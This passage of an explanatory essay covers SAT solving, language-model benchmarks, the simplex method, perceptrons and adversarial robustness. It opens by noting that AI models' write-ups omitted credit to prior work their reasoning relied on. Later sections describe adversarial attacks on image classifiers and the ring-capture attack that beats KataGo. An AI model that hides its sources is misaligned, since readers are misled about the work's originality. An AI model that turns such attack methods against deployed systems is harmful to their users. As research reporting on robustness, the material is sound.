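Someone who suspects a lucky score can run the finished method a few more times, which should take much less work than the search that produced it. Checking that a method is new is much harder, because it means showing that nothing in the earlier literature matches it. Like the claim that no better colouring exists, a claim of novelty has no short certificate. Both models' write-ups barely acknowledged existing work, even where the models' own reasoning showed that they had based their methods on it.

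## Satisfiability and linear programming: hard in the worst case, solved in practice

Engineers often need to know that something cannot happen, such as that no input makes a new chip give a wrong result. Such a claim, like the claim that no better colouring exists, has no short certificate in general. Yet programs called SAT solvers settle such claims every day.

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables makes every clause in a list true. A clause such as "A or not B or C" is true unless A is false, B is true and C is false. In 3-SAT, each clause has three parts.

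SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers have certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. For SAT, the certificate is a setting that makes every clause true, which can be checked by going through the clauses. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is also NP-complete, meaning that every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. The translation produces a formula that describes one run of the program that checks the original problem's certificates. The variables stand for the bits of the certificate and the contents of the computer's memory at each step. The clauses require each step to follow from the one before it and the last step to accept, so any setting that makes them all true contains a valid certificate.

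A method that solved every formula in polynomial time would therefore prove that P = NP. Known methods have much weaker guarantees. Trying every setting of n variables takes up to 2^n attempts. John D. Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) describes a 1985 algorithm by Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer that needs about 1.618^n steps for 3-SAT. Later algorithms brought this down to about 1.307^n, which is still around 10^116 steps for 1,000 variables.

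### Guess, propagate, learn, jump back

Most solvers for industrial formulas use conflict-driven clause learning, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996. Take these four clauses:

1. not A, or not C, or D
2. not A, or not D, or E
3. not C, or not D, or not E
4. B or C

The solver begins by guessing that A is true. That guess forces nothing else, so the solver guesses that B is true and then that C is true. Clause 1 now requires D to be true, so the solver sets D without guessing. Clause 2 then forces E to be true. But with C, D and E all true, clause 3 is false.

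Next, the solver works backwards to find the cause. Clause 3 rules out C, D and E all being true. Clause 2 requires E to be true whenever A and D are, so A, C and D cannot all be true. Clause 1 requires D to be true whenever A and C are, so A and C cannot both be true. The solver adds "not A or not C" as a new clause. Both deductions use a rule called resolution, which combines a clause containing a variable with a clause containing its negation and drops that variable.

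The guess about B played no part in the conflict, so the solver jumps back past it and keeps only the guess that A is true. The new clause makes C false, and clause 4 then makes B true. If the solver now guesses that D is false, every clause is true, whatever the value of E.

With four clauses, learning saves very little work. But if the solver had made 20 irrelevant guesses between A and C, a solver that only backtracked could run into the same conflict about a million times, once for each setting of those 20 variables, whereas the learned clause prevents every repetition.

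*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) lists several other parts of a modern solver, including frequent restarts and rules for choosing the next guess. A technique called watched literals saves a lot of time. A clause cannot force a variable's value while at least two of its parts are undecided, so the solver watches two parts of each clause and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false.

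If a formula has no solution, the learned clauses eventually produce a contradiction. The list of learned clauses is a certificate that a simpler program can check, though it may be very long. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to produce a 200-terabyte proof that every red-and-blue colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 contains a same-coloured triple with a² + b² = c².

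In the early 1990s, solvers could handle practical formulas with roughly 100 variables. In 2008, Carla Gomes, Henry Kautz, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman wrote that solvers could often handle structured formulas with more than a million. Faster hardware explains little of this growth. If solving a formula with n variables took time proportional to 1.307^n, a computer 1,000 times faster would handle only about 26 more variables in the same time.

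Chip designers use solvers to check that two versions of a circuit compute the same function, and software installers use them to find compatible package versions. Zhang and colleagues also mention scheduling, packing, network configuration and the search for security flaws in programs. AI agents have begun to improve the solvers. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes agents that started from five 2024 solvers and revised the code over dozens of rounds, using only benchmarks from the 2024 SAT Competition as feedback. The resulting solvers beat the winners of the 2025 competition.

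### Pigeons and random formulas

Some small formulas are very hard for these solvers. The pigeonhole formula, for example, encodes the obviously impossible task of placing n + 1 pigeons in n holes with no two sharing a hole. It has one variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. One clause per pigeon requires that it get at least one hole, and one clause for each hole and each pair of pigeons prevents both from using that hole. With 10 holes, there are 110 variables and 561 clauses. A standard solver without special tricks becomes extremely slow at around a dozen holes.

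Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of this fact needs a number of clauses that grows exponentially with n. Solvers of this type learn clauses by resolution, so no method of guessing lets them avoid this exponential growth.

Haken's theorem applies to resolution, and a solver that can also add inequalities finds the contradiction quickly. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, each pigeon's variables must add up to at least 1, so the total for all n + 1 pigeons is at least n + 1. Each hole's variables can add up to at most 1, so the same total, counted over the n holes, is at most n.

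The theorem also gives little idea of the size at which solvers start to have difficulty. Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi later proved a version in which at least 2^(n/20) clauses are necessary for large n. For 100 holes, this bound is only 32 clauses.

Random formulas are a second source of real difficulty. If a formula has m random clauses of three variables each, drawn from n variables, it almost always has a solution when m/n is well below 4.27 and almost never has one when m/n is well above. Solvers take longest near this threshold, where solutions are few and contradictions take many steps to derive.

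Part of the reason for a threshold is simple counting. Each clause rules out one eighth of all settings, so the average number of solutions is

2^n · (7/8)^m

which falls below 1 once m/n exceeds about 5.19. Beyond that ratio, most large formulas have no solution. The true threshold is lower because the average hides large differences between formulas. With 100 variables and 427 clauses, the average is about 200,000 solutions, although a large share of the formulas have none at all.

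The sudden drop has to do with "frozen" variables, which have the same value in every solution. A new random clause rules out all remaining solutions only if all three of its variables are frozen to the wrong value. If f of the n variables are frozen, this happens with probability (f/2n)³, which is 1 in 8,000 when 100 of 1,000 variables are frozen and about 1 in 11 when 900 are.

Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, describes the long effort to prove that the threshold exists. Ehud Friedgut had shown that the drop is sharp, but not that its position stops shifting as n grows. In 2026 Carenini, and shortly afterwards an OpenAI model, proved that the position converges to a fixed ratio of clauses to variables for every clause length of three or more. The OpenAI proof shows that in 3-SAT only about n^(1/3) variables are frozen, on average over the process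 of adding clauses. It uses this to show that the point at which the last solution disappears varies little. The figure of 4.27 comes from experiments and from a physicists' method that still has no rigorous justification.

Knowing that a solution exists does not help much in finding it. According to *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026), when clauses are long, a known fast search algorithm works only up to a clause-to-variable ratio of about 2^k ln k / k, where k is the clause length. For k = 20, ignoring smaller terms, this is about a fifth of the threshold.

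For random formulas, theory also comes close to predicting a failure rate. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that at any fixed ratio above the threshold, almost all large random formulas need exponentially long proofs in resolution, the method that solvers use. In practice, too, solvers can usually prove that a random formula near the threshold has no solution only if it has at most a few hundred variables. But industrial formulas are not random, so the theorem does not help a chip designer predict how long a solver will take.

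### Language models across the threshold

Random 3-SAT lets researchers change a problem's difficulty without changing the number of variables. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) gave five models random formulas with at most ten variables. In one version, they presented each formula as a menu. Every guest had a few likes and dislikes, and was content if the order included at least one dish they liked or left out at least one they disliked.

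GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did well far from the threshold, but near it they found a correct answer only about 10% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model tested, did better near the threshold than the others did away from it. The others also did better on formulas with many solutions, as one would expect if they were guessing, while R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions. A formula with ten variables has only 1,024 possible assignments, so no asymptotic theorem can explain these results.

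*SATBench* (2025) turned formulas into word puzzles. The best model, o4-mini, answered 89.4% of them correctly overall and 78.0% of the hard ones, where random guessing would get 50%.

Zhang and colleagues found that plain accuracy can be misleading. They gave 12 models random formulas with 75 variables, 320 at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Most of the models called nearly every formula satisfiable, so they scored almost perfectly below the threshold and were almost always wrong well above it. Only GPT-5's answers roughly followed the true curve, and even they changed too gradually.

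To remove this effect, Zhang and colleagues paired each formula that had no solution with a copy that had one because of a small edit. A model scored only if it got both right, so random guessing would earn 25% and always answering "satisfiable" would earn nothing. GPT-5 scored 79% with 25 variables and 35% with 50, where only about a fifth of its runs finished in time. MiniSat, a conventional solver first released in 2003, provided the correct answers for the whole study.

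Models also fail on 2-SAT, which is much easier in theory. Each clause has only two parts, so if X is false in "X or Y", Y must be true. A solver can therefore follow chains of forced values. The formula has no solution exactly when, for some variable, setting it to true forces it to be false and setting it to false forces it to be true. Checking this takes time proportional to the length of the formula.

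*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) uses 2-SAT formulas built around such contradictory loops. The table shows how often two open models correctly classified these formulas as having no solution.

| Clauses | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.7% | 100% |
| 20 | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| 50 | 56.7% | 81.7% |
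| 100 | 40.0% | 76.7% |

None of these formulas had a solution, so always answering "no" would have scored 100%. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 still did well on 2-SAT with 50 variables, so the difference between 2-SAT and 3-SAT matters for some models. But the decline in the table looks more like the result of small errors accumulating, as in the Tower of Hanoi, than an effect of NP-completeness.

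All of these models date from 2025 or earlier and worked without a solver. None of these tests directly measured how well a model translates a user's problem into clauses, which an agent with a solver would have to do.

### The simplex method

Linear programming, the technique behind the lower bounds on delivery routes, has a similar history. The points that meet all the constraints of a linear program form a solid with flat faces. If the sum to be maximised has a largest value, it occurs at one or more corners. The simplex method starts at one corner and moves along edges to corners where the sum is larger, until no neighbouring corner is better. Because the solid has no dents, that corner is the best overall. When several edges lead to larger sums, a "pivot rule" determines which one to take.

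George Dantzig's simplex method for solving linear programs was first used in 1948. Bach and Huiberts report in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025) that the number of steps it takes in practice grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. Yet for almost every major pivot rule, theorists have built linear programs on which the method takes exponentially many steps.

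Victor Klee and George Minty published the first such example in 1972. A version with three variables asks for the largest z such that

0 ≤ x ≤ 1

0.1x ≤ y ≤ 1 − 0.1x

0.1y ≤ z ≤ 1 − 0.1y

These constraints describe a slightly squashed cube with eight corners. Suppose the solver starts at (0, 0, 0) and uses a simple rule. It considers x, y and z in that order, and switches the first one between its lower and upper limit that makes z larger. The values of z along the way are

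0, 0.01, 0.09, 0.1, 0.9, 0.91, 0.99, 1

so the solver visits all eight corners. A single step straight up from the start would have reached the same maximum. With d variables, the same construction takes 2^d − 1 steps. For 50 variables, that is about 10^15 steps, or 36 years at a million steps per second. Klee and Minty chose their numbers so that Dantzig's own rule also took the long way round.

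Linear programming itself can be solved in polynomial time, even in the worst case. Leonid Khachiyan showed this in 1979 using another algorithm, the ellipsoid method. In practice the ellipsoid method is usually much slower than the simplex method, so anyone who chose between them by their worst-case guarantees would usually have picked the slower one.

Theorists first tried to explain the simplex method's speed by analysing random linear programs. But a random linear program has none of the structure of a real one. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed a compromise called smoothed analysis. An opponent picks the worst linear program, and random noise then changes every number in it slightly:

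smoothed cost = maximum over linear programs P of the average number of steps on P + noise

The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, measured on a scale where no constraint has length above 1. If σ is zero, this is worst-case analysis. If σ is large, the noise outweighs the original program, and the result is an average over random programs.

Spielman and Teng proved that for any fixed amount of noise, the smoothed running time of one version of the simplex method is polynomial. Bad cases for the simplex method depend on fine details that noise destroys. In the squashed cube with 50 variables, for example, the first step raises the objective by only 10^−49, far less than even the slightest measurement error.

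As a prediction, though, the original bound was useless. For d variables and n constraints, it was of the order of

σ^−30 · d^55 · n^86

so doubling the number of constraints multiplied it by about 8 × 10^25. Bach and Huiberts brought the bound down to

σ^(−1/2) · d^(11/4) · (log n)^(7/4)

plus a term of about d³(log n)² that does not depend on the noise. Noise 100 times smaller now raises the first term by a factor of only 10, compared with 1,000 for the previous best bound, from 2023. Their main idea was to let the algorithm choose its starting direction at random, instead of relying on the noise alone. They also constructed linear programs on which no simplex method can depend less on the noise, apart from logarithmic factors, because even the shortest path between some corners is that long.

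The explanation is still incomplete. Doubling d multiplies the new bound by roughly seven or eight, but the number of steps only roughly doubles in practice. Real linear programs also contain many exact zeros and ones, which noise would change. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) instead models how simplex software behaves, including how it scales its input and tolerates small violations of constraints.

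### Why do SAT solvers succeed?

Theorists have no explanation for why SAT solvers work in practice that is as good as smoothed analysis is for linear programming. SAT clauses contain no measured quantities that noise could be added to in the same way.

One proposal is that industrial formulas have small "backdoors", sets of variables that make the rest of the formula easy once they are set. If a formula with a million variables has a backdoor of 20, the solver needs to check only about a million easy cases, one for each way of setting those 20. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman introduced the idea in 2003 and found small backdoors in some practical formulas. But a solver has to search for a backdoor, and it may not find even a small one.

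Another proposed explanation is that variables in industrial formulas tend to form groups with few links between them, a structure that correlates with solving time. However, Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia showed in 2016 that formulas with very pronounced groups can still need exponentially long resolution proofs, so the grouping alone cannot explain why industrial formulas are solved in practice.

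Solvers may succeed on industrial formulas because these formulas have short proofs. Knot Pipatsrisawat and Adnan Darwiche proved that, with the right guesses and restarts, a clause-learning solver can find a proof not much longer than the shortest resolution proof, but their theorem does not explain where the right guesses come from. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that finding a reasonably short resolution proof is NP-hard, even when one exists. Solvers regularly find such proofs for industrial formulas, but nobody has identified a shared property of these formulas that guarantees success.

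### The fall of the exponential time hypothesis

In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. A strong version held that as clauses get longer, the best possible running time approaches that of trying every setting of the variables: for every ε > 0 there is a clause length k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. The strong version implies the original, so the refutation shows that the strong version is false too.

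According to Computational Complexity, the new algorithm takes time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

for any fixed clause length, where m is the number of clauses, and it even counts the solutions. The fraction log log n / √log n tends to zero, which is what refutes the hypothesis, but it does so very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 for n = 2^16 and is still 0.5 for n = 2^256. If the constant hidden in the O were 1, the bound would start to beat the older 1.307^n only at about 2^560 variables.

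OpenAI published a machine-checked Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, and Szeider confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result. Anthropic had independently found a refutation. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model discovered the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic has also formalised that proof in Lean.

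OpenAI asked Ryan Williams to lead the effort to understand the proof, and he recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable. Simpler proofs soon followed. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (John D. Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who had used ChatGPT extensively but credited themselves with the main ideas.

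None of this helps solve formulas in practice. Szeider's calculation shows that OpenAI's best version remains an exhaustive search on every input that fits in any computer's memory. The version in the main text of OpenAI's paper remains exhaustive up to 2^(10^10) variables. Exhaustive search is far slower than existing solvers. It would have to try up to 4 × 10^22 settings for the 75-variable formulas used to test language models, whereas MiniSat solves them in a fraction of a second.

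The algorithm does not speed up every NP problem either, even in theory. For example, translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the speedup disappears.

For decades, SAT solvers performed far better on industrial formulas than any theorem guaranteed. The theory changed in October 2026, but the solvers ran exactly as fast as before. Both before and after the change, a company had to run a solver on its formulas to find out how long they would take.

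### Attention bounds that lost their support

The strong hypothesis had also supported several results about transformers. Standard attention takes about N² comparisons for N tokens. Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues proved in 2022 that no method can do substantially better in general if the strong hypothesis is true. Josh Alman and Zhao Song found a sharper boundary in 2023, for vectors whose length is proportional to log N. If the numbers in the vectors stay well below √log N, a method that takes slightly more than N steps can approximate attention closely. If they may be as large as a constant times √log N, the strong hypothesis rules out doing this in N^1.99 steps, or in N to any other fixed power below 2.

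In 2024 Alman and Hantao Yu showed, under a related assumption, that transformers can find the most similar pair in a collection of documents, while architectures that run substantially faster than standard attention cannot.

Arguments of this kind often use a problem called orthogonal vectors. Given N vectors of 0s and 1s, the task is to find two that never have a 1 in the same place. SAT can be turned into this problem by splitting the n variables of a formula into two halves, each with 2^(n/2) possible settings. Each setting becomes a vector with one entry per clause. The entry is 0 if that setting alone makes the clause true, and 1 if it does not. A setting of the first half and a setting of the second together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors have no 1 in the same place.

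This produces about N = 2^(n/2) vectors in each group. A method that solved orthogonal vectors in N^1.9 steps would therefore solve SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps for every clause length, contradicting the strong hypothesis. Before October 2026, that was a good reason to believe no such method exists. SAT now has an algorithm that is much faster than 2^(0.95n) for large n, so the reason no longer holds.

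The refutation does not provide a faster method for orthogonal vectors or attention, because the translation runs only from SAT to those problems. Both may still need about N² steps, and theorists can assume this directly for orthogonal vectors, as Alman and Yu's result allows.

The bounds that relied on the strong hypothesis concerned how long attention takes to compute, not whether a model's answers are right, so losing them does not change any agent's failure rate. The depth limit on a single pass does not depend on either hypothesis, so it still holds.

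## Perceptrons, image recognition and Go

The earliest limits on what neural networks can compute don't depend on any conjecture, and they still hold. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied the simple networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the late 1950s. Minsky and Papert had published the core of the theory in 1967.

### Parity and connectedness

In their version, a perceptron takes as input a picture made of black and white squares. It has a set of detectors, each of which outputs 0 or 1 depending on at most k squares. The perceptron multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. The order of a task is the smallest k for which suitable detectors and weights exist.

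Some tasks that seem to need a view of the whole picture have a low order. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, give the example of deciding whether a figure is convex. One detector for each pair of squares outputs 1 if both are black and the point midway between them is white. Each detector needs to check only three squares, and the figure is convex if no detector outputs 1.

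Deciding whether the number of black squares is odd has the highest order possible. Suppose a perceptron does this for n squares with detectors that each examine at most k squares. The right answer doesn't depend on where the black squares are, so averaging the weights over all rearrangements of the picture doesn't change any answer. The total then depends only on the number of black squares, m, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m goes from 0 to n, the total has to cross the threshold n times, but a polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times. So k is at least n, and at least one detector must examine all n squares.

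This theorem is exact at every size, unlike the circuit bounds on transformers, but it still doesn't give a failure rate. For pictures with 20 squares, it rules out a perfect perceptron whether each detector can examine 19 squares or only one. Yet with 19 squares per detector, some perceptron gets all but one of the 1,048,576 possible pictures right, while with one square per detector, no perceptron gets more than about 59% right.

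Minsky and Papert also proved that no fixed order is enough to decide whether a figure is in one piece. Their proof uses a picture with 2m + 1 rows and 4m² columns, in which every odd-numbered row is completely black. The figure is in one piece exactly when each of the m rows in between has at least one black square, and checking that requires order m. For m = 50, the picture has about a million squares, and some detector must examine at least 50 of them. A program that works step by step can instead trace the figure's boundaries, and Minsky and Papert showed that it needs only about 40 squares of working memory for a picture of that size. Written reasoning helps transformers in a similar way.

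For perceptrons, these limits determined what training could achieve, because Rosenblatt had proved that his training method finds suitable weights if they exist. Transformer training has no such guarantee, and transformers often fail to learn parity even though suitable weights exist.

### The conjecture about deeper networks

A second layer makes parity easy to compute. One unit outputs 1 if at least one square is black, the next if at least two are, and so on. Adding their outputs with alternating weights of +1 and −1 gives 1 for an odd number of black squares and 0 for an even number. Minsky and Papert knew this, but they expected extra layers to be of little use in general. They had not proved this, and *A Revisionist History of Connectionism* (Berkeley, 1997) recounts that they called it an "intuitive" judgment.

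By the mid-1980s, researchers had a practical way to train networks with several layers. After 2,232 training examples, one small network learned to tell whether two bits differ, which is parity for two squares. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) asked whether one should be impressed that it learned at all or struck by how slowly it learned.

Minsky's doubts about connectedness lasted longer. In an online comment posted under his name, Minsky wrote that even a multilayer network cannot recognise connectedness unless it has about as many layers as the picture has points, though he admitted that he had no decent proof. Far fewer layers are enough, because a network can work out which points are joined by a path of one step, then of up to two steps, four, eight and so on. For a million points, this takes 20 rounds of two layers each, but each round needs around 10^18 units, so the method is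 hardly practical.

Historians disagree about how much harm the book did. In the standard account, it was almost solely responsible for ending the first period of neural network research. Papert admitted to "some hostility" behind the work and a wish to stop money and effort going into misleading applications. But he said readers had taken the book as proof that neural networks were dead when it had shown much less, and that more than half of it was about what perceptrons can do.

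The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that this reading took hold because symbolic AI, a rival approach, was becoming an institution and needed legitimacy. Berkeley also points to symbolic AI's successes, such as Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT, which solved algebra problems stated in English. Network researchers had nothing as impressive to show, and they had no method for training more than one layer of weights. With so many causes, it is hard to say how much funding the book itself cost the field. The theorems gave no reason to abandon deeper networks, because only the unproved conjecture was about them.

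### The summer vision project

In July 1966, while the theory of perceptrons was being developed, Papert planned a summer of computer vision work for MIT students. In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) set three goals: to divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos"; to describe the regions; and finally to name the objects.

The July target was a scene of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders with plain faces and an even background. In August the students were to move on to objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and then to tools and cups. The goal in the memo was "a significant part of a visual system", which is more modest than the plan to solve vision in one summer that people often describe, but it was still far harder than expected.

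How long it took to reach the goals depends on what counts as reaching them. In *Summer Vision Programs*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, one of the students, says the document he kept describing his programs from that summer is "of no technical interest". The *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) describes the group's continuing work on vision in detail. By the end of 1970, the group's robot could look at a simple structure of blocks and build a copy. Naming everyday objects in ordinary photographs took until about 2012, 46 years after that summer.

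No theorem had predicted this, and if anything, theory suggested that recognition should be easy. Jerome Feldman pointed out in the early 1980s that people recognise an object in about half a second, while a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, which leaves time for only about 100 steps in sequence. The network that made the breakthrough in 2012 had eight layers of weights. A shallow computation was enough, but finding the right weights required large collections of labelled photographs and much faster computers.

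Hans Moravec, who built robots at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, observed in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. In 1979 his own robot cart had needed about five hours to cross a room full of chairs. His explanation was that evolution has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent, so people notice the effort of reasoning but not of seeing or moving. This is a claim about human intuition and doesn't rank tasks by the computation they need. The later success of image recognition also shows that the difficulty was not permanent.

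### Adversarial examples

Image classifiers with high accuracy turned out to have a weakness that ordinary testing misses. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph can make a network misclassify it. If x is an image that the classifier f labels correctly as y, an adversarial example is an image x′ such that

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i, and f(x′) ≠ y

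Other definitions limit the total change instead of the change to each value.

The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Each image consists of 3,072 colour values from 0 to 255. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, give the usual limit as ε = 8/255, which means each value can change by up to eight steps in either direction. That allows about 10^3780 versions of each image.

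A simple calculation shows why random testing misses harmful changes to an image. Suppose a classifier adds up the image's 3,072 values, with weights of equal size but different signs. An attacker can shift every value in the direction that pushes the total toward the wrong answer, so the effects add up. With random shifts of the same size, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the total is smaller by a factor of √3072, or about 55. Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in a similar way.

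*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard ranking of defended classifiers. It uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and a classifier gets credit for an image only if all four fail (*Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms*, 2022). An undefended network typically scores close to zero. A strong model from 2019 scored 59.53%, according to RobustBench's documentation, and the leader in 2023 scored 71.07%, according to a copy of the ranking in Carlini's *Initial Query*. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the best score as 75.28%, from a 2024 model that classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model.

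In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported 76.63% for a classifier that uses randomness. This result comes from a version of the test designed for such classifiers, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The main defence is adversarial training, which looks for the weights w that minimise

average over images x of [ maximum over allowed changes δ of loss(w, x + δ) ]

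where the loss measures how wrong the answer is. In practice, the training program attacks each image, then adjusts the weights to resist the attack. It can't find the true maximum, so it trains on the worst change it happens to find, and a better attack may find a worse one. Many defences that looked strong had only made the existing attacks fail. When Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models, many scored over ten percentage points lower than reported, as *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts.

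Resistance to one kind of change also carries over poorly to others. The same survey describes a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When an image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack at every strength, the models did worse than random guessing.

Adversarial training also takes a lot of data. The 2023 leader used 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set contains. Adversarial training also tends to make classifiers less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 96 defended CIFAR-10 models with undefended networks of the same or similar design, and the defended models were 7.6 points less accurate on these images on average.

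Expressivity doesn't explain the remaining gap. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that CIFAR-10 images from different categories always differ by more than 50 steps in at least one colour value. Changing colour values by eight steps therefore can't make two such images identical. This means some function labels all the images correctly, even after such changes, but training has not produced it.

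But the benchmark is a poor guide to failure rates in use. Lorenz and colleagues object that even simple detectors can spot AutoAttack's changes almost perfectly, while other attacks succeed about as often and are harder to detect. Real-world attackers also don't have to stay within a limit of eight steps.

### Losing at Go to a weak player

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a program is safer if it is far better than people and has trained entirely against an opponent. They used KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves.

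The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. A hand-written rule about passing stopped it completely, so Wang and colleagues trained another attacker against the repaired program.

That attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. The attacker plays badly and loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

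KataGo's developer then added ring positions to the training. Soon afterwards, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a retrained version that searched only 32 positions per move, but it won again after further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) continued this work with newer versions and two other defences. The first three rows of the table come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

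| Program attacked | Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, plus newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
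| New Go program | Vision transformer instead of a convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware, so more search is not a practical fix. The defences did make attacks harder. Against the program with nine rounds of retraining, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that stopping any one fixed attack is easy, but the defended programs still failed against variations of the ring that a human player would barely notice.

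KataGo's developer had suspected that the blind spot came from the program's convolutional architecture, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. The transformer in the last row of the table has no such restriction, yet it had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots.

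Complexity theory had predicted that KataGo would have some weakness. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that perfect play on n × n boards requires exponential time under one common set of rules, and Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weak spots. But Robson's proof gives no reason to expect a weakness involving rings of stones, which beginners can learn to handle.

### Average inputs and chosen inputs

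KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was accurate, but it was almost no use for predicting its results against the attacker. The two figures are averages over different games, and the overall failure rate depends on how often each kind of game occurs. Suppose a Go program loses 0.1% of its ordinary games and 97% of its games against opponents who know the trick. If one game in 100 is against such an opponent, the program loses 1.07% of all games, about ten times its loss rate in ordinary games. If half of them are, it loses nearly 49%. Games against such opponents are also likely to become more common once the trick is known and people can gain something by using it.

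Worst-case analysis is appropriate for inputs that an opponent chooses, because the opponent looks for the worst case and uses it repeatedly, but the opponent has to find it first. Wang and colleagues could query a copy of KataGo's network without limit, and the ring attack still took 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. Once an attack exists, much less access may be enough. Without further training, the ring attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, and people have since used the attack by hand against several more.

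An agent that tidies a company's own spreadsheets gets few inputs of this kind, so its average failure rate is a reasonable guide. An agent that reads web pages and e-mail from strangers may get many, and tests on ordinary tasks don't measure how often such inputs will make it fail.

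## Program verification and the claim that alignment cannot be certified

Program verification means proving facts about software, such as that a program never crashes. A proof can cover every input, including the ones an attacker would choose, which tests on ordinary tasks miss. Two theorems limit what program verification can do in general, and several authors have concluded from them that nobody can certify an AI system as safe.

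### Two theorems about all programs

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program eventually stops on a given input or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it in every case. Suppose a program H did. One could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text. D loops forever if H answers "stops", and stops if H answers "runs forever". H's answer must therefore be wrong when D is given its own text.

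Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every property of what a program computes, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a program R could always determine whether a program outputs the word "delete" on at least one input. Some program Q has this property, and a program that loops forever on every input lacks it. To find out whether a program P stops on an input x, we can write a program T that runs P on x, discards the result and then behaves like Q. T has the property if P stops on x, and otherwise lacks it because T never outputs anything. R's answer for T would solve the halting problem, so R cannot exist. The same construction works for other properties.

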